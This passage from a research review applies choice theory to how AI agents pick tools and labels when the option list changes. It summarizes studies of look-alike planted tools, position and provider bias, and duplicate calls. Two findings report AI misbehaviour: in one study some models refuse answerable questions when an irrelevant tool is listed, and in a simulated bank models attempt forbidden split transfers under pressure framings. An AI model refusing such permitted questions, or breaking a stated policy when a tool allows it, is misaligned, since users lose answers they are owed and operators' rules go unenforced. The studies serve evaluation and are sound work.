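The correct label kept nearly all its probability, as elimination by aspects predicts. But the paraphrase got only about a third of the probability it shared with the original wording, whereas an equivalent option should get half. Rajput and colleagues had set criteria in advance for supporting each theory, and the result met neither. Jev seems to treat the paraphrase as a partial substitute for the original, though it gave the paraphrase a higher probability on a quarter of the texts.

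This result comes from comparing the same text with and without the paraphrase. Pooling different requests can produce a similar pattern even if the model satisfies IIA on every one of them. Suppose half of an agent's requests concern mail, and on these it picks "search_email" 90% of the time and "search_files" 10%. On the other half the shares are reversed, so overall the two tools are even. If an exact copy of "search_files" is added and Luce's rule holds for each kind of request, "search_email" gets 44% overall and the original "search_files" gets 28%. The overall odds change from 1 to 1 to about 1.5 to 1, even though the odds on each request stay the same.

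Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, where they asked language models to judge sets of three chatbot answers. When a set included answers from two closely related chatbots, the near-copy took votes mostly from its relative. The shift was 0.10 nats pooled over all prompts, but within individual prompts it was smaller and was clear for only two of the four judges. Logs of an agent's tool calls usually mix many kinds of request, so analyzing them requires the same care.

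### From two options to 255

Rajput and colleagues also lengthened the list to as many as 255 options, keeping A and B in the first two places. The typical shift grew steadily each time the list doubled.

| Options on the list | 4 | 16 | 64 | 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift with unrelated labels (nats) | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 1.02 |
| Shift with labels from the same collection (nats) | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
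| Accuracy with unrelated labels | 85.2% | 85.2% | 84.0% | 81.4% |
| Accuracy with labels from the same collection | 85.5% | 85.6% | 85.9% | 83.9% |

Unrelated labels did more harm than related ones, which is surprising because they should be easy to rule out. At 255 options, the unrelated labels together received 6.8% of the probability and shifted the odds against the correct label by an average of 0.31 nats. The related labels came from the same collection until it ran out, so the longest of the related lists also included some unrelated labels.

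In a test of an open model, the shift also grew steadily, but in a more helpful direction. Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026), in *Rigel-Ladon*, tested Laya, a small model that also returns one probability per option, on lists in which every longer list contained all the shorter ones. The odds of the correct label against a fixed rival rose with each doubling of the list, in both the released model and a version that the researchers had trained further. They measured this on raw scores, so the sizes aren't comparable with Jev's. The texts were also synthetic, and a language model supplied the labels. Still, the contrast with Jev suggests that the direction of the shift may differ between models.

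Khan and colleagues then asked how well short lists predict long ones. They paired the correct label with each rival in a separate two-option question and counted a full-list question as solved if the correct label won every pair. Accuracy calculated this way was within 4.7 percentage points of the measured accuracy on lists of 12 or 24 options. The probabilities implied by the pairs were much less accurate, missing the measured probability of the correct label by 9 to 23 points on average.

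Although the two methods gave similar accuracy, they agreed on whether Laya got a question right in only 78 to 94% of cases, depending on the model and the set of labels. Every disagreement breaks contraction consistency, because the label Laya chose from the full list lost at least one pair. Either the correct label won the full list but lost a pair, or it won all its pairs but a label it had beaten won the full list. The condition therefore fails in at least 6 to 22% of cases, though the order of the options may explain some of these failures.

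### Scoring each option separately

Rajput and colleagues ran the same tests on two other models to see where the dependence comes from. Kev-4B scores each option separately, then converts the scores into probabilities. Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a general language model, receives all the options in one prompt, and the researchers measured the probability it assigned to each option's name. Both models return identical results for identical calls.

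| | Kev-4B | Jev | Qwen3.5-4B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it reads the options | Separately | Not published | All in one prompt |
| Typical shift from one added option (nats) | 0.01–0.03 | 0.20–0.52 | 0.70–1.10 |
| Accuracy on contested texts, 2 options | 74.7% | 72.9% | 54.9% |
| Accuracy on contested texts, 255 options, mostly unrelated | 57.8% | 62.7% | 49.7% |

Kev-4B's odds barely change because its probabilities follow Luce's rule. The strength of option i is exp(s(i)), and the score s(i) doesn't depend on the other options. The odds between A and B are therefore exp(s(A) − s(B)) on every list.

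Teng and colleagues use Luce's theorem to show the reverse, that a model's probabilities must have this form if it never gives an option zero probability, ignores the order of the list and satisfies IIA. The proof compares every option with one reference option, r. The odds between A and r in a list of just those two give A a strength, and IIA requires the same odds on every other list that contains both, so these strengths determine all the probabilities. A model whose design allows the text of one option to influence the score of another can satisfy IIA only if it happens to ignore that text. Jev's internal design isn't public, but Rajput and colleagues infer from its behaviour that it reads the options together.

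Jev users can get separate scores by asking one yes/no question per option, such as whether the message is about a lost card. Other questions in the same call don't affect the answers, so a user can ask them all at once. This nearly eliminated the effect of adding an option, with a typical shift of no more than 0.02 nats. However, picking the option with the most probable "yes" gave the correct label 8.7 percentage points less often than asking the ordinary list question, and the gap grew to nearly 16 points with 128 options.

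That loss of accuracy seems to come more from Jev's yes/no questions than from separate scoring in general. Teng and colleagues trained two open language models to score each option without seeing the others, and trained the same models on the same data to choose from a list. Averaged over five test sets, separate scoring was 0.9 points less accurate with one model and equally accurate with the other. It trailed by about four points on the one test set with no counterpart in the training data, so it may still be less accurate on unfamiliar tasks. Their training compares the scores of all the options with the right answer, which independent yes/no questions don't do, and this probably helps.

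In *Joint or Per-Option?*, Stekel (2026) found that separate scoring beat joint scoring in much smaller models by 2.8 to 5.8 points on a scale that corrects for guessing, depending on whether the two methods got equal computation or equal numbers of training steps. The advantage appeared only in models that had already learned to score how well one text matches another. Separate scoring also took 5 to 13 times as many passes through the model, although Teng and colleagues' design avoids the extra passes by reading all the options in one pass while hiding them from each other.

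Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026) take a middle way in *Consider, Then Choose*, first scoring each option alone and then having the model compare the few leading options in a series of differently ordered lists. With Jev, accuracy was 81.5%, compared with 80.6% for a single list question. They wanted to stop the order of the options from changing the answer, and they didn't test added options. An option eliminated in the first stage can't affect the comparison in the second, but the remaining options can still affect one another.

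Separate scoring has two weaknesses that matter for tools. A new option can still cause an error by getting the highest score, which is how Kev-4B lost 17 points of accuracy on the longest lists. Separate scoring also handles duplicates badly. When Rajput and colleagues added the paraphrase, the correct label lost probability in Kev-4B, much as Luce's rule predicts, but hardly any in Jev. Teng and colleagues suggest merging duplicates before giving the model the list.

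### Language models choosing between investments

The shifts also occur in models that weren't built for classification. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (July 2026), Buchanan and Foster tested twelve general language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Each model chose between two investment portfolios described by their expected return and risk. They then added a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than either of the first two. This addition gave the model no reason to reconsider its choice between the original portfolios.

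The researchers scored each model from 0 to 1 with the index 2 / (1 + exp(|D|)), where D is the change in the log-odds between the original portfolios. A score of 1 means the odds stayed the same, and 0.5 means they shifted by 1.1 nats. The average scores ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B, with GPT-4o at 0.30 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet at 0.50. The researchers could read the probabilities of Llama and Gemma exactly, but sampling noise may have somewhat lowered the scores of models whose probabilities they had to estimate from repeated answers.

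Buchanan and Foster call IIA the weakest of the six conditions of rational choice they tested, but in their results eleven of the twelve models scored even lower on treating two identical portfolios alike. Most of the models favoured one position on the list, and the researchers suspect that this bias also makes the odds less stable when the list grows. Every model reliably gave the higher probability to a portfolio that was better in both respects, and nearly all ranked portfolios consistently. Because the order of preference was fairly stable and only its strength shifted, the added portfolio could change a choice mainly when the original two were close.

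Removing an option can have similar effects. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes this instability in language models answering a survey about values, and illustrates it with a question about the importance of family. The answer "not at all important" has very little probability, but removing it might lower "very important" from 84% to 75% and raise "not very important" from 7% to 15%. That would violate both IIA and regularity, which requires that removing an option never make a remaining one less likely.

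### What carries over to tools

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, applies the Jev result to tools. If a model of this kind decides which tool an agent calls next, changing the tool catalogue can shift choices among the unchanged tools, even for requests unrelated to the new tools. This is an inference from the Jev study, not a separate measurement.

That inference is reasonable when the selector is such a model. One of Teng and colleagues' test sets includes some questions about choosing tools, but they don't report separately how added options affected those questions. For an agent built on a general language model, the mechanism carries over best, because the selector reads all the tool definitions in one input, much as Qwen3.5-4B-Base read all the labels.

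The effect sizes carry over less well to tool choice. The options in the Jev study were short names of topics and intents, whereas a tool definition may run to several hundred words and include a parameter schema. Rajput and colleagues warn that options with rich descriptions may behave differently. Longer definitions could make the right tool easier to recognise, which would leave fewer close choices, or the extra text in an irrelevant tool's definition could interfere more.

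Agents also have more freedom in how they respond than these experiments allowed. Jev had to pick a label, and the language models in the portfolio test had to answer with a single letter. An agent can reason before it calls a tool, ask the user a question or call nothing, and it may recover from a poor first call later in the task. None of these experiments measured whether this freedom makes the choice more stable.

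The effect of a shift in the odds also depends on how the agent chooses a tool from its probabilities. If it always takes the most probable tool, a shift of 0.2 nats changes a choice between two tools only when their probabilities are within about ten percentage points of each other. If it samples, the same shift changes how often it calls each tool on every request where more than one tool is plausible. Suppose an agent searches mail for Ana's invoice in 70% of runs and files in 30%. Adding a weather tool that moved the odds by 0.2 nats towards the file search would cut the share of mail searches to about 66%, even if the agent never called the weather tool.

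## Experiments that add look-alike or equivalent tools

A user who connects a second mail server gives the agent new tools that closely resemble the old ones. For a given request, a new tool may be a look-alike, which resembles the right tool but is wrong, or an equivalent, which would work just as well. Several groups have tested adding such tools, using full tool definitions instead of the short labels in the Jev study.

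### Planted look-alikes

In *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) gave models 12 ordinary tools for weather, arithmetic, files, web search and databases, and added altered copies of some of them. Each copy, called a canary tool, has a specific flaw, so a call to it shows what kind of mistake the model made. They tested six commercially hosted models and two small open models.

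| Kind of planted tool | Its flaw | Example of a mistaken call | Tasks with such a call, hosted models | Same, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability mirage | Advertises power the task doesn't need | "advanced_news_search" for news about Nvidia's earnings | 21.6% | 19.7% |
| Prerequisite blindness | Needs a login that its description omits | "private_read_file" for a local note | 9.4% | 20.9% |
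| Granularity trap | Covers only one special case | "get_forecast_mumbai" for a Mumbai forecast | 2.7% | 10.6% |
| Semantic decoy | Returns stored, possibly stale data | "find_online" for the latest exchange rate | 2.1% | 14.4% |
| Temporal decoy | Is marked with an old date | "news_search_2023" for the latest news | 0.9% | 25.5% |
| Parameter trap | Requires a key the agent doesn't have | "get_weather_v2" for the weather in Delhi | 0.8% | 24.5% |

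Each model worked on 120 tasks under three conditions: with no planted tools, with the kinds of planted tools assigned to that task, and with all six kinds. The researchers ran each task three times per condition with the tools in different orders, for a total of 8,640 runs across all models.

Their main measure is the susceptibility rate, which is the share of the model's tool calls in each task that go to planted tools, averaged over tasks. In one run, the task was to convert 5 miles to kilometres. The right tool, "convert_units", was on the list, but GPT-4.1 called "advanced_convert_units", a planted copy advertised as having research-grade accuracy. If that is the only call, the rate for the task is 1. If the model then calls "convert_units" as well, the rate is one half, and the run counts as a recovery.

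| Model | Susceptibility, assigned kinds | Susceptibility, all six kinds | Runs with a planted call, assigned kinds | Recovered afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.010 | 0.004 | 3% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.034 | 0.018 | 9% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.041 | 0.013 | 7% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.049 | 0.077 | 11% | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.178 | 0.118 | 31% | 55% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.291 | 0.715 | 40% | 37% |
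| GPT-4.1 | 0.311 | 0.244 | 43% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.378 | 0.167 | 45% | 18% |

The 82% for Opus 4.8 comes from only 11 runs. Runs that recovered completed the task 52% of the time, compared with 16% for runs that didn't.

The look-alike tools that the hosted models chose were mostly ones that advertise greater power. When Anand and Chattaraj toned down those claims, GPT-4.1 still called such a tool on 49% of the relevant tasks, down from 58%. But some of these calls may not have been mistakes. If "advanced_convert_units" returned the right distance at the same price, it would be an equivalent tool. The same goes for "get_forecast_mumbai" when the user wants a forecast for Mumbai.

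Planting all six kinds lowered susceptibility in all six hosted models except Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anand and Chattaraj suggest that capable models read descriptions more carefully when they have more competing tools to choose from. Llama's susceptibility also fell, but only because it nearly stopped calling tools.

The drop in the hosted models is odd under choice theory. The longer list contains every tool on the shorter one, so on a task that needs one call, regularity implies that the chance of calling a planted tool shouldn't fall. But the share of GPT-5.2's runs that called one fell from 31% to 19%. Many tasks need several calls, so this isn't a strict test of regularity, but the drop resembles the laptop effect, where adding a poor option draws people to a better one.

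The two Claude models completed about as many tasks with planted tools as without, while the OpenAI, Google and small open models completed fewer. GPT-5.2's completion rate fell 11 percentage points with the assigned kinds of planted tool. With all six kinds, Qwen3-8B's fell 48 points and Llama's fell 29. The tools returned invented data, so success means carrying out the task properly, not finding a true answer.

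Adding look-alike tools seems to reduce an agent's accuracy more than adding the same number of unrelated ones. In *Mem2ActBench* (2026), a model picked the right tool in 94.5% of cases when no other tool was listed. Adding four random tools lowered this to 93.5%, while adding four look-alikes lowered it to 69.75%. Even when the model picked the right tool, it filled in the inputs less accurately with look-alikes present. *SkillCoach* (2026) has a similar result for skills, which are packaged instructions that an agent can load for a particular kind of work. With 50 extra skills on the list, replacing unrelated ones with look-alikes lowered selection scores from 0.84 to 0.59 for GPT-5.5 and from 0.87 to 0.71 for Claude Opus 4.7. The score runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and unnecessary skills.

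### Choices among the original tools

All these experiments record whether the model chose the added tool. A model violates contraction consistency when adding a tool makes it switch from one original tool to another. GPT-4.1's switch to the added "advanced_convert_units" is therefore not a violation, but a switch from "convert_units" to the web search would be.

Anand and Chattaraj classify each call as going to an original tool, a planted tool or an unknown one, so their susceptibility rates don't distinguish among the 12 original tools. If a planted weather tool made a model search the web instead of the database, the run would count as resisting the look-alikes. The released logs include runs without planted tools, so someone could look for such switches by comparing them with the runs that have planted tools, although the order of the tools also varied between runs. *Mem2ActBench* can't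 be reused in this way because its lists start with a single tool, so a model has no other original tool to switch to.

In *Looking Is Not Picking*, a study of attention inside small open models, Chen (2026) tested whether models pick the wrong tool because they overlook the right one. The models initially picked the right tool in 702 of 900 cases, pooled over three models, from a standard function-calling benchmark. Chen then added a second copy of the right tool's definition to the prompt. This corrected about 33 of the 198 failures but turned about 29 of the successes into failures.

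Those roughly 29 cases violate contraction consistency. The model switched to a tool it had passed over when the only addition was a copy of the tool it had picked. Sampling noise can't explain the switches, because Chen always took the highest-scoring tool. Accuracy barely changed, from 78.0% to 78.4%.

Reordering the list had much the same effect as adding a tool. When Chen moved the right tool to the top without adding anything, about 36 failures became successes and about 36 successes became failures, so accuracy stayed at 78.0%. Some of the harm from adding a tool may therefore come from the change in order.

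### A favourite provider or a favourite position

When tools are equivalent, any of them can do the task, so a model's choices show what influences it when the request doesn't determine which tool to use. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected ten groups of five interchangeable services, for tasks such as weather forecasts and translation, and wrote 100 requests for each group. They ran each request five times, rotating the list so that every service came first once.

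Two numbers summarise a model's choices within a group. If P(i) is the share of choices that go to service i, the provider preference is

½ Σ |P(i) − 1/5|.

The provider score is 0 if all five services are chosen equally often and 0.8 if one is always chosen. It equals the share of choices that would have to move to another service to make the split even. The position score applies the same formula to places on the list. A model that always picks the first tool scores 0.8 for position but 0 for provider, because the rotation puts each service first equally often.

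| Model | Provider preference | Position preference |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 |

In most groups, a model either favoured one provider largely regardless of list order or had no favourite and chose based on order, a pattern these averages don't show.

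Blankenstein and colleagues treat an even split as ideal because they are concerned with fairness to providers, but it is close to the worst case for someone who wants to predict the agent's choice. A model that chooses evenly among five services will pick a different one in 80% of repeated runs. If a model instead calls the same weather service regardless of order, it gets the worst possible score for provider preference, yet its choice is easy to predict while that service stays on the list. Their proposed remedy uses a small model to remove unsuitable tools, then picks at random from the rest. This cut the average of the two measures from 0.380 to 0.094 but made choices vary more from run to run.

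The researchers also found that DeepSeek's choices at first varied strangely between runs, and they traced this to a silent update of the model. In a test that compares choices before and after the tool list changes, such an update could be mistaken for an effect of the new list.

### Inserting a tool moves the others

A new tool changes the positions of the tools listed below it, so position preferences can alter a choice even if the model would not choose the new tool. Several experiments measured these preferences. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) offered models two tools with identical descriptions. *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) had agents choose among ten data services by their descriptions. Li and colleagues used lists of two, three and five tools that could do the same job, and varied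 one part of the metadata at a time.

| Tools on the list | Models | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two with identical descriptions | GPT-4.1 | Used the first in 80% of cases and the second in 14% | Faghih and colleagues |
| Two with identical descriptions | GPT-5.4 mini and nano | Picked the first 72 percentage points more often | Wang |
| Two that differ only in name | Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Picked the first in 92–100% of trials | Li and colleagues |
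| Ten with nearly the same description | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Picked the first in 61–79% of trials | Tang and colleagues |
| Ten with distinct descriptions | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Picked the first in 8–25% of trials | Tang and colleagues |
| Two, of which only one can copy in a person the user named | Five models | Picked the suitable one every time, in either place | Li and colleagues |

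Position alone can determine which of several look-alike tools a model chooses, but it matters much less when the tools' definitions give the model a reason to choose one. Wang found that the order effect in GPT-5.4 nano disappeared when one of the tools didn't cover the region or language that the user needed. Two tests on small open models gave similar results. In Chen's test, success barely depended on the right tool's position if the other tools were clearly different. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports no consistent preference for either end of a 15-tool list.

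People seem far less sensitive to order than AI agents. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), a study of shopping, found that listing a product first raised its chance of being chosen by 90 percentage points with GPT-4.1 Nano and lowered it by 35 with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The effect on human shoppers was 4 points and not statistically significant.

A developer can't look up which position a model prefers, because studies of the same model can disagree. Wang found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first of two neutral listings in only 21% of trials. Li and colleagues found that the same model always picked the first of two order-placing tools when only the names or descriptions differed. The two studies used different prompts and tool formats, which may be enough to reverse the preference.

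The effect of adding a tool depends on which list positions the model prefers. Suppose a model always picks the first suitable tool, and its list has mail tools A and B in that order. If the host adds an equivalent tool C at the bottom, the model still picks A. If the host adds C at the top, the model picks C. Both choices satisfy contraction consistency because the list order acts as a fixed ranking. The model's choice can violate contraction consistency only if the host also reorders A and B, for instance by sorting the tools by newly added server names.

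A model that prefers the second position is less stable, even if A and B keep their order. It picks B from the list A, B. Adding C at the top moves A into second place, so the model switches from B to A. This breaks contraction consistency, although A and B themselves haven't changed. Adding new tools at the end avoids the problem for both models.

Even that may not be enough if the arrangement of options the model has ruled out also affects its choice. Huang and colleagues tested this with 20-option questions, keeping the leading candidates at the same positions and letters while rearranging the rest. This changed 15% of the answers from Qwen3-8B and 6% of those from Gemma 4 12B. For Qwen, that was nearly as many as a full reshuffle changed, and for Gemma it was over half as many. The options were answers, not tools, so the rates may differ for tool lists.

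### Whether the odds hold on longer lists

To separate the pull of metadata from the pull of position, Li and colleagues fit a conditional logit model, a standard statistical model of choice. It gives the tool in position i the probability

P(i) = exp(βx(i) + γ(i)) / Σ exp(βx(j) + γ(j)),

where the sum covers all tools on the list. In a test of descriptions, x(i) is 1 if the tool has a detailed description and 0 if it has a brief one. The number β measures the preference for detailed descriptions, and γ(i) measures the advantage of position i.

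This is Luce's rule with a position bonus, so it assumes IIA. If IIA holds, β should be the same on every list, apart from estimation error. The estimates in the study's appendix show that the assumption clearly fails for descriptions. The table shows Gemini 3.5 Flash's choices of a tool to send an email. The last row assumes that an added copy takes half the share of the tool it duplicates and nothing from the other tool, as elimination by aspects would predict.

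| | One detailed, one brief | One detailed, two brief | Two detailed, one brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of β | 1.59 | 3.50 | −1.83 |
| Odds of a detailed tool against a brief one | 4.9 to 1 | 33 to 1 | 1 to 6.2 |
| Odds if copies split their share | 4.9 to 1 | 9.8 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |

Adding a second brief tool makes the detailed one much more attractive, while adding a second detailed tool makes the brief one the favourite. If copies simply shared choices between them, the shifts would be in the same directions but far smaller. Gemini seems to favour whichever description is unusual on the list. These odds compare tools in equal positions. The shares a user would observe also depend on position, so they may move less.

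DeepSeek V4 Pro shows the opposite tendency with server names. On lists of five tools, it preferred whichever of two server names three of the tools had, whether that name was the more or the less common one in the ecosystem. A developer who estimated either preference from one list could get even its direction wrong on another.

The preference for certain parameters is more stable. In the email task, all five models favoured a tool with a field called "to" over one with "recipient_id", whether the list had two, three or five tools. The strength of this preference, β, did vary. When the list grew from three tools to five, it rose from 4.13 to 5.17 for GPT-5.4 mini and fell from 4.56 to 3.15 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, though some of this may be estimation error. Most estimates for two tools are too imprecise to compare, because the models nearly always picked the first tool, which left little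 variation to analyse.

*BiasBusters* also tested removing tools, and this experiment is the closest of these studies to a direct test of contraction consistency. Blankenstein and colleagues offered Qwen3 235B only two, three or four of the five sentiment-analysis services. The model's preferences depended heavily on which services remained, especially when there were only two, and removing tools could strengthen or weaken them. The paper reports only how uneven the choices were overall, so readers can't tell whether the favourite from the full list was still the favourite on the shorter ones.

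### When a swap between equivalents matters

If two mail tools return the same messages on the same terms, it doesn't matter to the user which one the agent uses to find Ana's invoice. But if one charges more or responds more slowly, a user whose agent switches to it pays more or waits longer without having asked for the change.

Tool choices also matter to providers, since many services earn money per request. Blankenstein and colleagues found that models chose some services up to ten times as often as others that did the same job. A change in list order could move income from one company to another even if every user still gets a correct answer.

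Privacy is probably the strongest reason to count a swap as a real change. If one mail tool comes from the company that already hosts the mailbox and the other from a third party, an agent that switches to the third-party tool sends Ana's name, the search terms and perhaps the invoice to a company that had no part in Monday's request. Wang tested whether praise in a description made models more likely to choose a tool that asks for more data access than the task needs, and the effect was at most 3 percentage points. However, the requests in that test included an explicit statement that the task required no personal data, which few users would think to mention.

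Swaps also matter more when a tool changes something. An agent that saves a task in one project tracker on Monday and looks for it in another on Tuesday won't find it, even if either tracker would have been fine for both steps. Duplicate tools can cause a different problem, because the model may use both. In the test by Faghih and colleagues, GPT-4.1 made correct calls to both identical tools in about 13% of cases. Calling both wastes a little time if the task is a search, but could result in paying a bill twice if it's a payment.

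Finally, tools that look equivalent may perform differently. Tang and colleagues ran all ten of their Amazon data services beforehand, so they knew which questions each could answer. The best answered 92%, and four answered none. With the original descriptions, the agents got answers to about 89% of questions. In one set of trials, competing sellers had rewritten the descriptions until they were nearly identical. The agents mostly chose whichever service was listed first, and they got answers to only about 30% of questions, close to the 28% that random choice would give.

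## Experiments that give a tool or take one away

When a user connects a weather service, the agent gains a tool but can still answer from its own knowledge, ask a question or say that it can't help. A change to the tool list can make the agent switch from one of these responses to another, and an experimenter who records only which tool the agent called won't notice the switch.

### A tool the question doesn't need

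Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, asked six models questions they could answer without help, then asked the same questions with a related but useless tool on the list. They wrote 500 pairs of questions in ten subject areas, with one tool for each area. Only one question in each pair needs the tool. For the weather tool, that question might be about the current weather in Paris, and the other about which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather.

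Each model answered the questions that don't need a tool under three conditions: without the tool, with the tool, and with the tool after using it in the same conversation. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether the answers were right.

| Model | Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool | Called the tool | Correct after using the tool earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% | 39.0% |
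| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% | 56.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% | 63.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% | 94.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% | 99.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% | 65.2% |

The "called the tool" column is for the condition without earlier use. Across all six models, the share of correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5% when the tool was on the list. Four models lost a third or more of their correct answers, while GPT-OSS and Grok lost almost none. The researchers ran each question only once per condition, so the small changes in GPT-OSS and Grok could be noise, but the drops in the other four models are far too large to be noise.

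Most of the correct answers that Flash-Lite lost when given the tool were lost without calling it. It once correctly identified an anemometer when it had no tools, but with the weather tool on the list it replied that it could only provide weather information. Llama called the tool in three quarters of trials, so unnecessary calls probably explain more of its losses than of Flash-Lite's.

A test that scores only tool choice would miss Flash-Lite's problem. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used set of tool-calling tests, has "irrelevance" categories in which no listed tool fits the request and the model should not call one. Flash-Lite did well by that standard, leaving the tool alone in 461 of 500 trials. But it answered only 117 questions correctly, so in at least 344 trials it neither called the tool nor gave the right answer. Grok called the useless tool in 80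 trials, which would count as 80 errors on an irrelevance test, yet it answered every question correctly.

Flash-Lite's behaviour clearly violates regularity, the condition that adding an option never makes an existing one more likely. It failed to give the right answer in 0.6% of trials when it had no tool, but when the tool was available, it made no call and failed to give the right answer in at least 69%. Adding the tool therefore made a failure that was already possible without it much more likely.

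A model that sees only a weather tool might infer that it is running inside a weather app and should decline other requests. Paturi and colleagues favour a similar explanation, that some models treat the tool's function as a limit on what they may answer. The inference doesn't justify most of these refusals, because a person using a weather app would still expect an answer to a question about the atmosphere.

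The researchers say models lost the most answers where the question was closest to the tool's function. With a tool for definite integrals on the list, the median model answered only 37% of questions about indefinite integrals. Unit conversion doesn't fit this pattern well. The median there was 91%, the highest of the ten areas, even though the conversion tool could arguably answer some of the questions meant to need no tool, such as how many metres are in a kilometre.

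After using the tool earlier in the same conversation, models recovered 410 of the 1,056 answers they had lost when it appeared, but they lost 232 others. Some of these changes are probably noise. GPT-OSS, for example, recovered eight answers and lost nine. Llama recovered 165 and lost 31, which is much harder to attribute to chance. The effect of a tool list can therefore depend on what has already happened in the conversation.

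### Telling the model that tools are optional

Paturi and colleagues then repeated the experiment with an extra instruction in the system prompt. It told the models that tools are optional, that tools don't limit which questions a model may answer, and that a model should answer directly when the tool isn't suitable. The instruction raised the average share of correct answers from 63.5% to 88.0% on questions that didn't need the tool.

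| Model | Correct, tool not needed | Correct, tool needed | Called the tool when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.4% → 64.4% | 78.8% → 95.8% | 85.8% → 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.4% → 93.8% | 98.6% → 94.0% | 99.2% → 97.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.6% → 93.4% | 95.4% → 86.8% | 98.2% → 98.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 94.6% → 95.2% | 84.6% → 79.8% | 94.4% → 72.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100.0% → 97.6% | 86.0% → 85.4% | 99.6% → 89.8% |
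| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.0% → 83.6% | 35.0% → 87.2% | 100.0% → 99.6% |

On questions that do need the tool, four of the six models became less accurate. GPT-OSS called the tool much less often, which probably explains its loss. Gemini 2.5 Pro called it about as often but still lost nearly nine points. But Llama and Flash-Lite improved so much on these questions that the average across the six models rose from about 80% to 88%. A developer would have to test the instruction on the model in use, because it helped some models on both kinds of question, while GPT-OSS lost accuracy on one kind and gained almost nothing on the other.

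Model developers can also address unnecessary calls during training. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes adding tool definitions to training conversations in which the model calls no tool. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 69.6% and 66.4% on BFCL's two irrelevance categories, compared with 36.3% and 29.0% for its predecessor. The report attributes the improvement to this change, although a new version of a model usually differs in other ways too. Llama 3.3 70B, which often called the useless tool in the experiment by Paturi and colleagues, scored 65.4% and 39.5%. These scores measure how often a model avoids calling unsuitable tools, but not whether it then gives the user a good answer.

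### A tool that makes a forbidden act possible

Some tools let an agent break a rule it previously had no way to break. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested this in a simulated bank. The bank's policy prohibited single transfers above $1,000 and splitting larger ones to get around the limit.

The researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B the same requests and policy with and without a tool for making transfers. When the models had the tool, the researchers ran each request in two settings, one that blocked forbidden transfers and one that let them go through. An attempt to make a forbidden transfer counted as a violation even if the bank blocked it.

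| Kind of request | Llama 3.1 70B, violations with tools | Mistral 7B, violations with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, with no added pressure | 63% | 0% |
| Describes the transfer as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| Requires arithmetic before the transfer | 82% | 57% |
| Claims administrative authority | 44% | 26% |
| Describes an emergency | 12% | 18% |

The study's main weakness is that a model without a transfer tool cannot make a forbidden transfer, so the violation rate in the text-only condition was zero by design. In that condition, the researchers could judge only what the models wrote. Llama never suggested breaking the policy, but Mistral did so in 18% of the arithmetic and emergency cases and 2% of the authority cases, even though the paper's abstract says that both models complied perfectly. Mistral's rate in the emergency cases was also 18% with tools.

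Llama's results are still some evidence that the tool mattered. Without the tool, the model could have offered to split a $2,000 transfer into two, which would have counted as a violation in text. A fairer comparison would ask the text-only model to write out the exact transfer order it would submit, so that the model has the same opportunity to break the rule in both conditions.

In the paper's example, the model splits the $2,000 into two transfers in the setting where transfers go through, but tries to send the full amount in the setting where they are blocked. This difference is hard to explain. When the model made its first call, it hadn't seen the result of any transfer, and the researchers had turned randomness off, so that call should have been the same in both settings. Either some randomness remained or the settings differed in another way.

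Yu and colleagues also report that Llama attempted violations in 82% of the arithmetic cases but completed them in only 41%, and argue that blocking hides bad intentions. But the bank blocked forbidden transfers in only one of the two settings, so if the 41% counts completed transfers across both, it would be half of 82% even if Llama behaved identically in each.

Switching to a newly added tool doesn't violate contraction consistency, so a model can pass a test of that property while doing something its instructions forbid. Flash-Lite failed the same kind of test without calling any tool. Testers need to check separately whether an agent's choices are consistent and whether it is allowed to make them.

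### When the needed tool is missing

If a server withdraws the tool an agent was going to use, contraction consistency doesn't constrain what the agent does next, so researchers can only judge whether it responds well. The agent might say that the tool is missing, ask the user a question, use a substitute, or call a tool that isn't on the list.

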